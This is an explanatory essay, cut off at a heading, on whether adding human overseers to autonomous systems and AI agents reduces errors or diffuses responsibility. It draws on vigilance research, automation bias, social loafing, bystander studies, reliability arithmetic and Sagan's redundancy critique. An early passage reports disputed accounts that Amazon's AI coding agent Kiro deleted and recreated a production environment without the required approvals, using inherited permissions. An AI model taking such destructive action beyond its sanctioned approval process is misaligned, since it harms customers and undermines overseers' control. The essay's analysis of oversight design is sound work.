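# Human oversight of autonomous systems: do extra reviewers prevent errors or dilute responsibility?

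## What a second overseer is meant to do

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that at least one person supervises the system, usually with the authority to change what it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition and describes reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. Such systems range from a ship's autopilot to an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. The overseer's job is to notice when the system goes wrong and to act on it. When an organisation begins to doubt a system, it often appoints another overseer.

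Amazon added a peer review requirement after an outage in December 2025. The outage affected one service, which its cloud customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. According to accounts given to the Financial Times and relayed in Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans*, an AI coding agent named Kiro ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had inherited unusually broad permissions from the engineer using it, so the change went through without approval. Amazon disputes this account. In a February 2026 statement, it denied that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls, a mistake it said could happen with any developer tool or with none. It also listed a new safeguard, "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires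 a colleague to review access to the live systems.

A month later, The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change under a wider rule (*Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times). Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false.

When an engineer requests access, they know a colleague will review the request, and the colleague knows the engineer has already looked at it. Together they may catch mistakes that the engineer alone would have missed, but each may also do a little less because the other is there. Which happens depends on how they divide the work, what each can see of the other's findings, who is responsible for deciding to step in, and how much time they have.

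### Two jobs and four steps

A reviewer is an overseer who checks an output or action before it takes effect. Other overseers watch a system that is already acting and stand ready to stop it or take over. The difference matters most when the overseer does nothing, because an action awaiting review stays on hold, while an autopilot that is drifting off course keeps drifting. Reviewers therefore fail mainly by approving what they have not properly examined, and watchers by failing to intervene.

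Both jobs need the same four steps: notice, understand, decide and act. Suppose a ship on autopilot leaves its planned track. The officer has to see the gap, work out that it is an error rather than a deliberate change of course, decide that it is large enough to justify taking over, and turn the ship while there is still room. The intervention threshold is the amount of evidence or deviation at which an overseer speaks up, stops the system or takes over. All four steps have to fit within the time budget, which is the time between the first visible sign of the error and the point where nobody can undo it.

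The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed a similar sequence for bystanders at an emergency. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, before helping, a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that they are responsible for acting. The third step is easy to overlook when designing oversight. A person can see and understand a problem but still conclude that someone else is responsible for it.

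Sterz and colleagues reach a compatible list from a different direction, by asking what an overseer must have in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive and carry through a decision;
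- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

A malfunctioning stop button removes the first. Watching self-driving vehicles can be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, which undermines the third, however conscientious the person is. Adding an overseer helps only where the new person has something the existing one lacks, so a second person with the same broken stop button doesn't make the system safer.

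### Watching together and checking in turn

In simultaneous monitoring, two or more people watch the same system at the same time, like two parents watching one child in a swimming pool. In sequential checking, one person checks an item and then another checks it again, as when a second nurse recalculates a patient's dose of medicine. The research literature calls these arrangements parallel and sequential redundancy. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the crews who monitor autopilots on aircraft and large ships as the standard case of parallel redundancy.

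Sequential checks differ in what the second reviewer sees. In a blinded check, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's figure. In an unblinded check, she receives that figure and confirms it, which is quicker and makes visible slips easy to correct, but she may agree with a wrong number because she has already seen it. Blinding is meant to limit dependence, the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes another's more likely. Adding reviewers helps much more when dependence is low.

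When a radiologist circles a suspicious spot on a mammogram, as Cymek points out, a colleague can verify that area quickly and give the rest of the image less attention. Airport screening often limits the second check further. One screener examines the X-ray of every bag and passes only suspicious items to another for a closer look. The second screener can clear a bag that the first wrongly suspected but never sees the bags that the first waved through, so even with two people checking, only one can catch a hidden knife.

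### Bridge teams and two-pilot crews

Shipping and aviation have the longest record of people jointly watching automation. A ship is navigated by a bridge team. The officer of the watch is in charge of navigation for a set period, a lookout watches and listens for hazards, and a helmsman steers when the autopilot is not in use. The master, who commands the ship, sometimes joins them, as does a marine pilot, a local expert who comes aboard to guide the ship through difficult waters. An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. One flies, often by instructing the autopilot, while the other, called the pilot monitoring, checks the aircraft, the automation and the pilot who is flying.

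Automatic steering reached merchant ships in the 1920s and airliners in the 1930s, long before most workplaces had any automation to watch. Both industries kept several qualified people at the controls afterwards. Both also have official investigators who reconstruct accidents from voice recordings and instrument data. Their published reports often show what each person saw, when they saw it and whether they spoke. This record is biased towards errors that got through, because an error that a second officer caught in time may leave no trace beyond a remark on the bridge.

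### Why one watcher is often not enough

One reason to add a second overseer is that the first will miss things. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying the problems of wartime radar operators, had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They detected fewer of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a long watch for rare events the vigilance decrement. Rarity also has an effect separate from time on task. Cymek cites several studies in which searchers missed a larger share of targets when targets were scarce, as they are in breast screening, which finds about 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 cases.

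Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used Mackworth's result in a broader argument about the operators of industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The clock test does not support so strong a claim, since Mackworth's volunteers went on catching most of the jumps, but a monitor who misses a substantial share of rare failures is still a poor last defence.

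Bainbridge also describes problems that affect even an attentive operator. Manual control skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when a failure occurs. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over at once has no such preparation. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Where failures develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that a plant that could not have one should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

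Bainbridge observed that if an operator only monitors and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong, the supervisor will not be able to take over either, unless the supervisor has kept up the relevant knowledge and skills. It is also hard to keep an operator alert by artificial means. Having operators write down readings fails because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Airport checkpoints insert fake threat images into the X-ray stream so that screeners find something more often, but Bainbridge thought that staging failures of the automation itself would teach operators to distrust it.

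*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend critically on technology, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It also described a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures.

Trust in the machine can cause another kind of error through automation bias, which is relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. A standard definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, describes the aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s. Automation bias produces two types of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a writer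 overlooks a wrong word that the spell-checker did not flag. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction despite contradictory information, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a road-closed sign. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon said that in one of its outages of early 2026 an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". That would be a commission error only if the engineer had information at hand that contradicted the advice, which is unclear from the account.

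### Less effort, or less of a duty to act

Two more effects appear only when people work together. One is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Research on it began with Ringelmann's rope-pulling measurements. In the figures known to later psychologists, two people pulled at 93 percent of the sum of their individual strengths, three at 85 percent and eight at 49 percent. Textbooks long described Ringelmann as a German psychologist or psychology student. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, traced the original article and found that he was a French agricultural engineer with only a secondary interest in groups, who had collected the data in the 1880s. He attributed the loss mainly to poor coordination. People who pull at slightly different moments waste force even if everyone is trying hard.

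Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated force lost to poor coordination from force lost to reduced effort. They blindfolded students and placed confederates behind them on the rope, who swayed it and made sounds of exertion without pulling. Each student was pulling alone, so poor coordination could not explain any loss. Students still dropped to 85 percent of their solo performance when they believed two others were pulling with them, and to 86 percent when they believed five were. Most of the loss came with the first one or two supposed helpers.

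The term "social loafing" comes from *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979), a study in which students were asked to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71 percent of the sum of their individual capacities, and groups of six produced 40 percent. Part of the loss came from sound waves cancelling and voices being out of step, so a second experiment used headphones and blindfolds to make people believe they were shouting with others when they were shouting alone. It found that reduced effort accounted for a sizable part of the loss.

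Efforts add up when people pull a rope or make noise together, so six loafing students are still louder than one. Checking an autopilot is different because a single detection can be enough and a skipped check can go unnoticed. But the conditions that encourage loafing are also familiar from sign-off procedures. Cymek lists a low chance that anyone will evaluate the individual's contribution, a co-worker who performs well, and contributions that duplicate each other. The same literature also contains evidence that people sometimes work harder in front of others on simple, well-practised tasks, and sometimes compensate for a partner they think is weak.

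Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) seated students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. One participant, actually a recorded voice, appeared to have a seizure. The students could not hear what any other listener was doing. Of those who believed that only they had heard, 85 percent reported the emergency before the voice cut off. The share was 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening and 31 percent among those who believed four others were. The decline was steep, though the samples were small, with 13 students in the smallest.

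The students who failed to report were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané judged that they were still undecided about whether to act. Those who knew of other listeners said afterwards that this had not affected their behaviour, so surveys that ask overseers whether a colleague's presence affects them may be unreliable.

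The victim needed at least one person to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one person in a group would have reported by a given time, and applying their formula to the percentages above gives about 85 percent for one, two or five listeners alike. Extra listeners therefore added almost nothing to the chance of a report by the end of the seizure, and they made early help less likely. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having helped, while a group of five had none. That delay might be harmless when there is plenty of time to respond.

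Latané and colleagues saw the two effects as related, with social pressure divided among the members of a group in both cases. But they affect different steps. Loafing weakens noticing and understanding because the person looks less carefully, and it shows up in how long people look or how many readings they check. Diffusion weakens deciding and acting. For example, a lookout might scan the horizon with full attention and see a light closing on the ship, but say nothing because he thinks the officer must have seen it too. He has not loafed, so a measure of how hard he was looking would not predict his silence.

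## The arithmetic of adding reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors, independently of each other. The first misses 30 percent of errors and the second misses 30 percent of those, so together they miss 9 percent and catch 91 percent. A third such reviewer raises the share caught to 97.3 percent. If n independent reviewers each catch an error with probability p, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cymek gives the same figures, and adds that people who duplicate each other's work are rarely independent.

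Even when reviewers are fully independent, the gains shrink quickly. Out of every 100 errors, the second reviewer catches 21 that the first missed, the third catches about 6 more and the fourth about 2, though each spends as much time as the first. The formula also holds only if reviewers work as hard as they would alone, anyone who sees an error acts on it, and a single objection is enough to stop the action.

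### When reviewers miss the same errors

Analysts who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident need to know how much a second operator or inspector helps. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) shows that they can badly underestimate the risk if they assume that errors are independent. In its example, either of two valves is enough to keep a system working, and an operator forgets to open a valve of this kind 1 time in 100. If the two lapses were independent, both valves would stay shut 1 time in 10,000. But if the valves are side by side, and anyone who forgets one is sure to forget the other, both stay shut 1 time in 100, which is a hundred times as often as the assumption of independence implies.

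The same problem arises when one person checks another's work. Swain and Guttmann call full independence between the two "most unusual", but they also think a checker is unlikely to miss every error the first person made. They therefore place three levels of dependence between these extremes. In the table below, N is the chance that a reviewer working alone misses an error.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed | Errors missed by both, per 10,000, if N = 0.3 | Errors missed by both, per 10,000, if N = 0.01 |
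|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 900 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1,005 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1,200 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1,950 | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 3,000 | 100 |

For reviewers who each miss 30 percent of errors, low dependence increases the number of errors that get past both by only about 12 percent compared with independent review. For reviewers who each miss only 1 percent, low dependence multiplies that number by six, and high dependence multiplies it by fifty. The formula for low dependence is equivalent to a 1 in 20 chance that the second reviewer repeats the first one's miss, and an independent check the rest of the time. Even an excellent second reviewer will therefore miss at least 5 percent of the errors the first one missed. That minimum rises to 14 percent at moderate dependence and 50 percent at high dependence. Dependence still adds more errors in absolute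 terms when reviewers are poor, but it removes a larger share of the protection that good reviewers seem to offer.

Swain and Guttmann expect dependence to rise when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. They illustrate the levels with a man checking his own tax return. If he adds each column again in the same direction, dependence is high. If he adds from the bottom up, it is low, although he may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day, his arithmetic is close to independent, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. A tax firm working from his records could catch his arithmetic mistakes but not an expense that is believable but wrong. A reviewer who sees only the first reviewer's summary has the same limitation.

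Several chances to notice an error can amount to one. In another of their examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly 1 time in 100 and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. When the first instrument appears to need adjusting, he adjusts it. When the second does too, he becomes suspicious 9 times in 10 and finds his mistake. If he isn't suspicious by then, he won't become suspicious at the third either. All three instruments therefore end up wrong 1 time in 1,000, a tenfold reduction in risk that comes entirely from the second instrument.

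Reviewers who never communicate can also tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy, and any reviewer catches 95 percent of them, while the other half are hard, and any reviewer catches 45 percent. Each reviewer still catches 70 percent overall. But two reviewers working separately catch about 85 percent, rather than the 91 percent expected if their misses were unrelated, because most of the errors the first reviewer misses are hard ones. Blinding the second reviewer doesn't change this, but choosing one with different skills or information might, if the errors that are hard for one person are easier for the other.

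The handbook's levels help show how sensitive a team's performance is to dependence, but they are weak evidence about any particular team. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of the handbook rested on their own judgement, and they told analysts to use real data instead wherever it existed. Their chapter on dependence mainly covers successive tasks performed by one person, and it leaves out negative dependence, where one person's failure makes the next more careful or two colleagues compete to find mistakes. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, later objected that the levels do not consistently cover the range of possible dependence.

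Later guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, focuses on how the first failure affects the person who acts next, who may have less time or worse working conditions. This is helpful for thinking about oversight, because a first reviewer who uses most of the available time makes the second more likely to miss an error. The numbers remain uncertain, however, and *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) still describes dependence among human actions as a critical source of uncertainty.

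### When each reviewer does less

Suppose social loafing leads each of two reviewers to check only a share e of the items, and each catches 70 percent of the errors in those. If they choose their items independently, the pair catches 1 − (1 − 0.7e)^2 of all errors. When both check 80 percent of the items, they catch 81 percent of the errors. When both check about 65 percent, they catch 70 percent, the same as one reviewer who checks everything, and if they check less than that, they catch fewer errors than that reviewer would.

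It also matters which items they skip. Two reviewers may both skim the last pages of a long document, or both approve routine-looking changes without checking them. If they skip exactly the same items, the pair catches 0.91e of the errors, and the break-even share rises to about 77 percent. If each covers what the other leaves out, each can check just half the items and the pair will still match one full-effort reviewer. Dividing the work clearly therefore does better than two partial checks that overlap by accident, though no item gets a second look.

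Moderate loafing does not necessarily cancel the gain from a second reviewer. If two reviewers each slackened to 85 percent of full effort, as the rope-pullers studied by Ingham and colleagues did, and each chose independently which items to check, they would still catch 84 percent of errors. The rope-pulling figure may not apply to checking, however, and some measured losses are larger. Cymek cites an experiment with a simulated chemical plant in which pairs did not check significantly more than people working alone. Good reviewers also have less room to slacken. If each would catch 99 percent of errors alone at full effort, the pair does no better than one such reviewer once each checks less than about 91 percent of the items.

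These calculations hold effort fixed, but people choose how carefully to look. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modeled that choice. Each member of a team monitors a system separately. Careful monitoring takes effort, and if everyone misses an error, each member suffers the same penalty. A member who knows that others are checking has less to gain from being careful, so each person's miss rate rises as the team grows. The team can still improve if the benefit of extra reviewers outweighs the reduced effort.

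Cheng states the condition for this in terms of the elasticity of marginal monitoring cost, but it can be put more simply. Adding reviewers helps if each further halving of a reviewer's miss rate takes more effort than the last, because it is then efficient for several people to each do the easy part of the checking. If every halving takes the same effort, the number of reviewers makes no difference, because reviewers slacken exactly enough to keep the team's overall chance of failure constant. If later halvings take less effort, adding reviewers makes failure more likely. That could happen where understanding an item takes most of the work and finding its faults is then comparatively quick.

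The model's assumption that every member bears the full penalty, however large the team, favours adding reviewers. If the organisation instead divided a fixed amount of blame among them, doubling the team would double the chance of failure in the case where every halving of that chance takes the same effort. But Cheng's team members care only about penalties and effort, whereas real reviewers may also take pride in their work or worry about the people an error would hurt. The model shows that more reviewers can be worse than fewer, but not how often this happens.

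### When everyone waits for someone else

An overseer can check thoroughly, see the error and still leave it to somebody else. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game with this structure and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had studied. Each of n people decides whether to act. Everyone gains b if at least one person acts, but each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. On a ship's bridge, b might be avoiding a collision and c the embarrassment of challenging a senior officer who turns out to be right.

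You would rather stay silent if you expect someone else to act, and act if you expect everyone else to stay silent. Suppose everyone stays silent with the same probability q. Acting gives you b − c for certain. Staying silent gives you b unless all the others stay silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so the chance that nobody acts is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

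The results below are for a personal cost of one tenth of the benefit.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10 percent, the ratio of cost (c) to benefit (b). Each person's expected gain is b − c at every group size, the same as if they had acted themselves, so nobody gains from having colleagues who could act instead.

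The equilibrium depends on strong assumptions. It requires that everyone has already noticed and understood the error, that they decide at the same moment without talking or seeing what the others do, and that they all face the same cost and benefit. Overseers can often talk to or watch each other. A lookout can ask whether the officer has seen the light, and can speak up if the officer does nothing for the next ten seconds. This makes silence less likely, but it uses some of the time available to act. Costs also differ, because a junior officer usually risks more by challenging a captain than the captain does by correcting a junior.

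Darley and Latané's seizure experiment only partly fits Diekmann's game. As the game predicts, individuals were less likely to report the seizure in larger groups. But some lone listeners also failed to report it, which the game rules out, and the chance that nobody would report it barely changed with group size. *Let George Do It* confirms that larger groups in the game are more likely to produce no volunteer, but adds that many large social groups have overcome free-rider problems of this kind.

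Naming an owner is one way to overcome these problems. The game has other equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the rest never do, but people need a rule to know who that person is. The rule also lets the owner know that nobody else will step in. It works only if everyone knows who the owner is at that moment, the owner has seen the problem, and the owner is better off acting than leaving the problem alone.

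Naming an owner can also lead everyone else to stop checking because it is no longer their job. If they do, and the owner notices 70 percent of errors, 30 percent go unanswered, far more than the share in the table that go unanswered because people wait for each other. One remedy is to let the owner decide whether to intervene but still require everyone else to report what they see. Telling the owner is usually less of a burden than taking the controls, so people are less likely to stay silent. If the burden of speaking up falls from 10 percent of the benefit to 1 percent, the chance that three people all stay silent falls from 3.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

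### Who can stop it, and on how much evidence

Overseers rarely know for certain that something is wrong. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes how people decide on uncertain evidence. In this theory, each item raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but a few look normal, and some harmless items look odd. The reviewer intervenes when suspicion passes a certain level, called the intervention threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also stops more harmless items, and raising it does the reverse. The reviewer can reduce both kinds of mistake only with better evidence or more skill at reading it.

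The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, a reviewer working alone should object whenever the probability of a fault is above F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent. A reviewer who waits to be 90 percent sure is behaving as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss. For the reviewer personally, that may be accurate, if colleagues complain about every delay and nobody ever traces a missed fault back to one person.

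With several reviewers, the outcome also depends on whose objection counts. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 70 percent of faulty items and 10 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty.

| Rule | Faulty items stopped, out of 10 | Harmless items stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 7.0 | 99 |
| Two reviewers, either can stop it | 9.1 | 188 |
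| Two reviewers, both must agree to stop it | 4.9 | 10 |
| Three reviewers, any one can stop it | 9.7 | 268 |
| Three reviewers, a majority can stop it | 7.8 | 28 |
| Three reviewers, all must agree to stop it | 3.4 | 1 |

Two reviewers catch the familiar 91 percent of faults only if either one can stop the item, and that rule produces almost twice as many false alarms as a single reviewer. If both must agree to stop it, they catch fewer faults than one reviewer would. A majority of three catches more faults than a single reviewer and raises fewer false alarms, but it takes three people's time and a procedure for counting their votes.

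An organization can easily adopt one of these rules by accident. If an action needs two approvals, either reviewer can stop it by withholding theirs. If it needs approval from only one of two reviewers, it is stopped only if both refuse, and an engineer who hears no from one can ask the other. Airport checkpoints that give only suspicious bags a second look follow this second rule.

When either reviewer can stop an item, the pair catches more errors partly because it objects more often, as a single reviewer with a lower threshold would, but also because the second person contributes new evidence. Suppose a reviewer's levels of suspicion form two bell curves of equal width, one for faulty items and one for harmless items. A lone reviewer would then have to object to about 32 percent of the harmless items to catch 91 percent of the faulty ones, while the pair catches the same share by objecting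 to 19 percent.

Reviewers can also adjust to a stricter rule, under which an item is stopped only if both reviewers object. If they know the rule, each can object on weaker evidence, and together they can detect 91 percent of faults while stopping about 20 percent of harmless items. That is nearly as good as the pair in which either could stop the item. The rule therefore matters less than whether reviewers know it and set their thresholds to match. If both object only when they are fairly sure, as each would if deciding alone, they will miss about half the faults under this rule.

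A colleague's silence can also move the threshold. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that an item is faulty, then learns that a colleague has looked and raised no objection. If the colleague checked independently and performs as in the table, silence is three times as likely for a harmless item as for a faulty one, so the reviewer can reasonably lower the probability of a fault to 25 percent. But if the colleague only glanced at the item, or stayed silent because the first reviewer hadn't spoken either, the silence carries little or no information and the probability should stay close to 50 percent. A reviewer who sees only that a colleague approved an item can't tell which of these happened.

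### Sagan's case against redundancy

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, US authorities sent more guards to nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his main passages on each.

An extra component can bring down all the others. Sagan illustrated this with jet engines, assuming that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the remaining engines, for example by starting a fire. If each engine fails 1 time in 100 and the aircraft can fly on any one of them, the chance of losing all power is 1 percent with one engine, about 0.8 percent with two and about 1.2 percent with three. A third engine therefore makes the aircraft less safe than it would be with one. Similarly, each extra guard is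 another chance of hiring an insider who helps the attackers. Overseers with the authority to take over a system can also cause harm unintentionally by doing so at the wrong moment, a risk that the formula for joint detection leaves out.

Another reason is shirking. The backup components engineers work with are usually unaware of each other, but people know who else is on duty and may leave the work to them. Sagan argued that technical writing on reliability rarely accounted for this difference.

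His remaining reason is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. He interpreted the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals, and engineers worried that cold weather would make the first one slow to close. According to Sagan, four senior managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold impaired both seals. Competing explanations emphasise pressure to launch or NASA's procedures for accepting risk.

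The independence formula gives a rough estimate of how much riskier engineers' behaviour would have to become to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If a second reviewer cuts misses from 30 percent to 9 percent, engineers would have to submit more than three times as many faulty changes for as many to get through as with one reviewer. If the two reviewers' misses are highly dependent, the pair misses 19.5 percent, and about one and a half times as many faulty changes would be enough.

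Critics accepted that these mechanisms exist but questioned their strength. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of shirking. Sagan had supposed that a lone guard was 75 percent effective and that every additional guard subtracted 15 percentage points from each one's effectiveness. Under the independence formula, the force's overall effectiveness then peaks at 84 percent with two guards and drops to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. Overall effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5 percent, overall effectiveness approaches 100 percent as guards are added. Bunn found the subtractive version less plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces,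 and their managers evidently don't think the guards have become useless.

Bunn also pointed out that colleagues can make people more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. More staff also lets managers require two people for critical tasks, so that an insider is never alone. But Bunn also described ways expansion can fail that Sagan had not mentioned. Managers may make existing guards work longer hours, or hire new ones quickly, with less training and weaker background checks.

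Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force as managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In an earlier conference version, infiltration by insiders could make security worse as the force grew. Shirking wasted resources and aggravated the effect of infiltration. Riskier behaviour did not by itself cause added guards to reduce security, but it made the system more vulnerable to that outcome. The outcome depended partly on the assumption that the organisation's capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew, so an organisation that added supervision along with staff would face less of this problem.

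Other replies questioned the comparison with spare components. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security. As Ghaffarzadegan summarises the objection, one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job, so additional guards are not spare copies. Similarly, a lawyer and a security engineer who review the same software release do different jobs, so neither is a backup for the other.

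In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished two ways failures can be related. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's, as when the second reviewer doesn't check something because the first approved it. In a common-cause failure, something outside the components affects both, as when two reviewers rely on the same outdated manual. Hiding the first reviewer's findings from the second can prevent the cascading failure, but the manual could still lead both to make the same error.

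Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how effectiveness changes with the number of guards. Bunn proposed measuring this relationship in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already stage. However, the guards would know they were in a test, and people who expect an attack have less reason to leave the watching to someone else.

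## Experiments with two people watching the same automation

Sagan and Bunn had to guess how far each guard's effectiveness falls when another guard is added. Psychologists have measured something similar in only a few experiments, in which people, mostly students, watched automation together. In some, researchers counted the failures that pairs and lone operators missed, and in others they recorded how often each person checked the automation, which measures effort directly.

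*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gave reasons to expect that a partner would help and reasons to expect the opposite. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of other people strengthens whatever response is already dominant. If so, an operator who habitually scans the gauges should scan harder with a colleague in the room, but one who habitually waits for the alarm might rely on it even more. In an experiment that Harkins and Szymanski published in 1989, participants had a task closer to an overseer's job, detecting brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

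### Student crews with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick recruited 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Each crew completed four simulated flights on a computer. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on the map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, so each crew had six chances to make an omission error. It also gave six wrong directives, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it was not, which created six chances to make a commission error.

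Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. One-person and two-person crews did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, on either type of error.

An earlier experiment in the same report shows where the omission errors came from. Eighty students did the same tasks alone, half with the aid and half without. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The events were therefore easy to see, but students with the aid stopped looking for them. They did not trust it blindly, since they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. In a sense, then, a student working alone in the crew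 experiment already shared the monitoring with a machine, and adding a co-pilot brought the number of monitors to three.

The crews also received different instructions. Some were told they could verify the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must verify and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could verify and 3.31 for crews told only that they must. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive made no detectable difference. A short lesson about a specific mistake therefore helped more than a second person, an on-screen reminder or a general order to check, although crews who had the lesson still followed about 43 percent of the wrong directives.

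None of the instructions reduced omission errors, likely because people can catch an event only by continuing to scan when the aid shows no alert for it. A wrong directive does appear on the screen, where it can remind a trained person to check the gauge.

The co-pilots in this experiment were not well placed to help, because they were busy and had no power to stop an action. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring, but also gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to imitate a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Only the pilot could press the buttons. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds before returning to normal. In that time the co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the gauge and tell the pilot, and the pilot had to respond. If a directive was wrong, the pilot might press the button before the co-pilot had looked.

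The researchers also counted errors without measuring how often anyone looked at the gauges. Pilots may have relaxed because they had a co-pilot, or co-pilots may have concentrated on their sums. Some co-pilots may have seen a problem and said nothing. Each explanation would produce the same error totals but need a different remedy.

### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), makes the stronger claim that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. A non-significant difference does not establish that. The NASA report gives no separate averages for pairs and solo crews, but it gives the spread of scores, which is enough to estimate roughly how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

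If a lone operator misses 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and a partner's misses are independent, the pair would miss only about 0.6. An experiment with 48 crews of each kind and the published spread would detect a gain that large more than nine times in ten. The pairs therefore almost certainly did not get the benefit that independence would give.

The experiment had little chance of detecting a smaller benefit. If the second student prevented half an error per crew, about a quarter of the misses, the chance of detecting it was only about one in four, and a reduction of that size would be worth having in a real cockpit. The result is good evidence against the optimistic arithmetic but poor evidence that a second person adds nothing, and it gives no reason to think that pairs do worse.

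### Professional pilots, always in pairs

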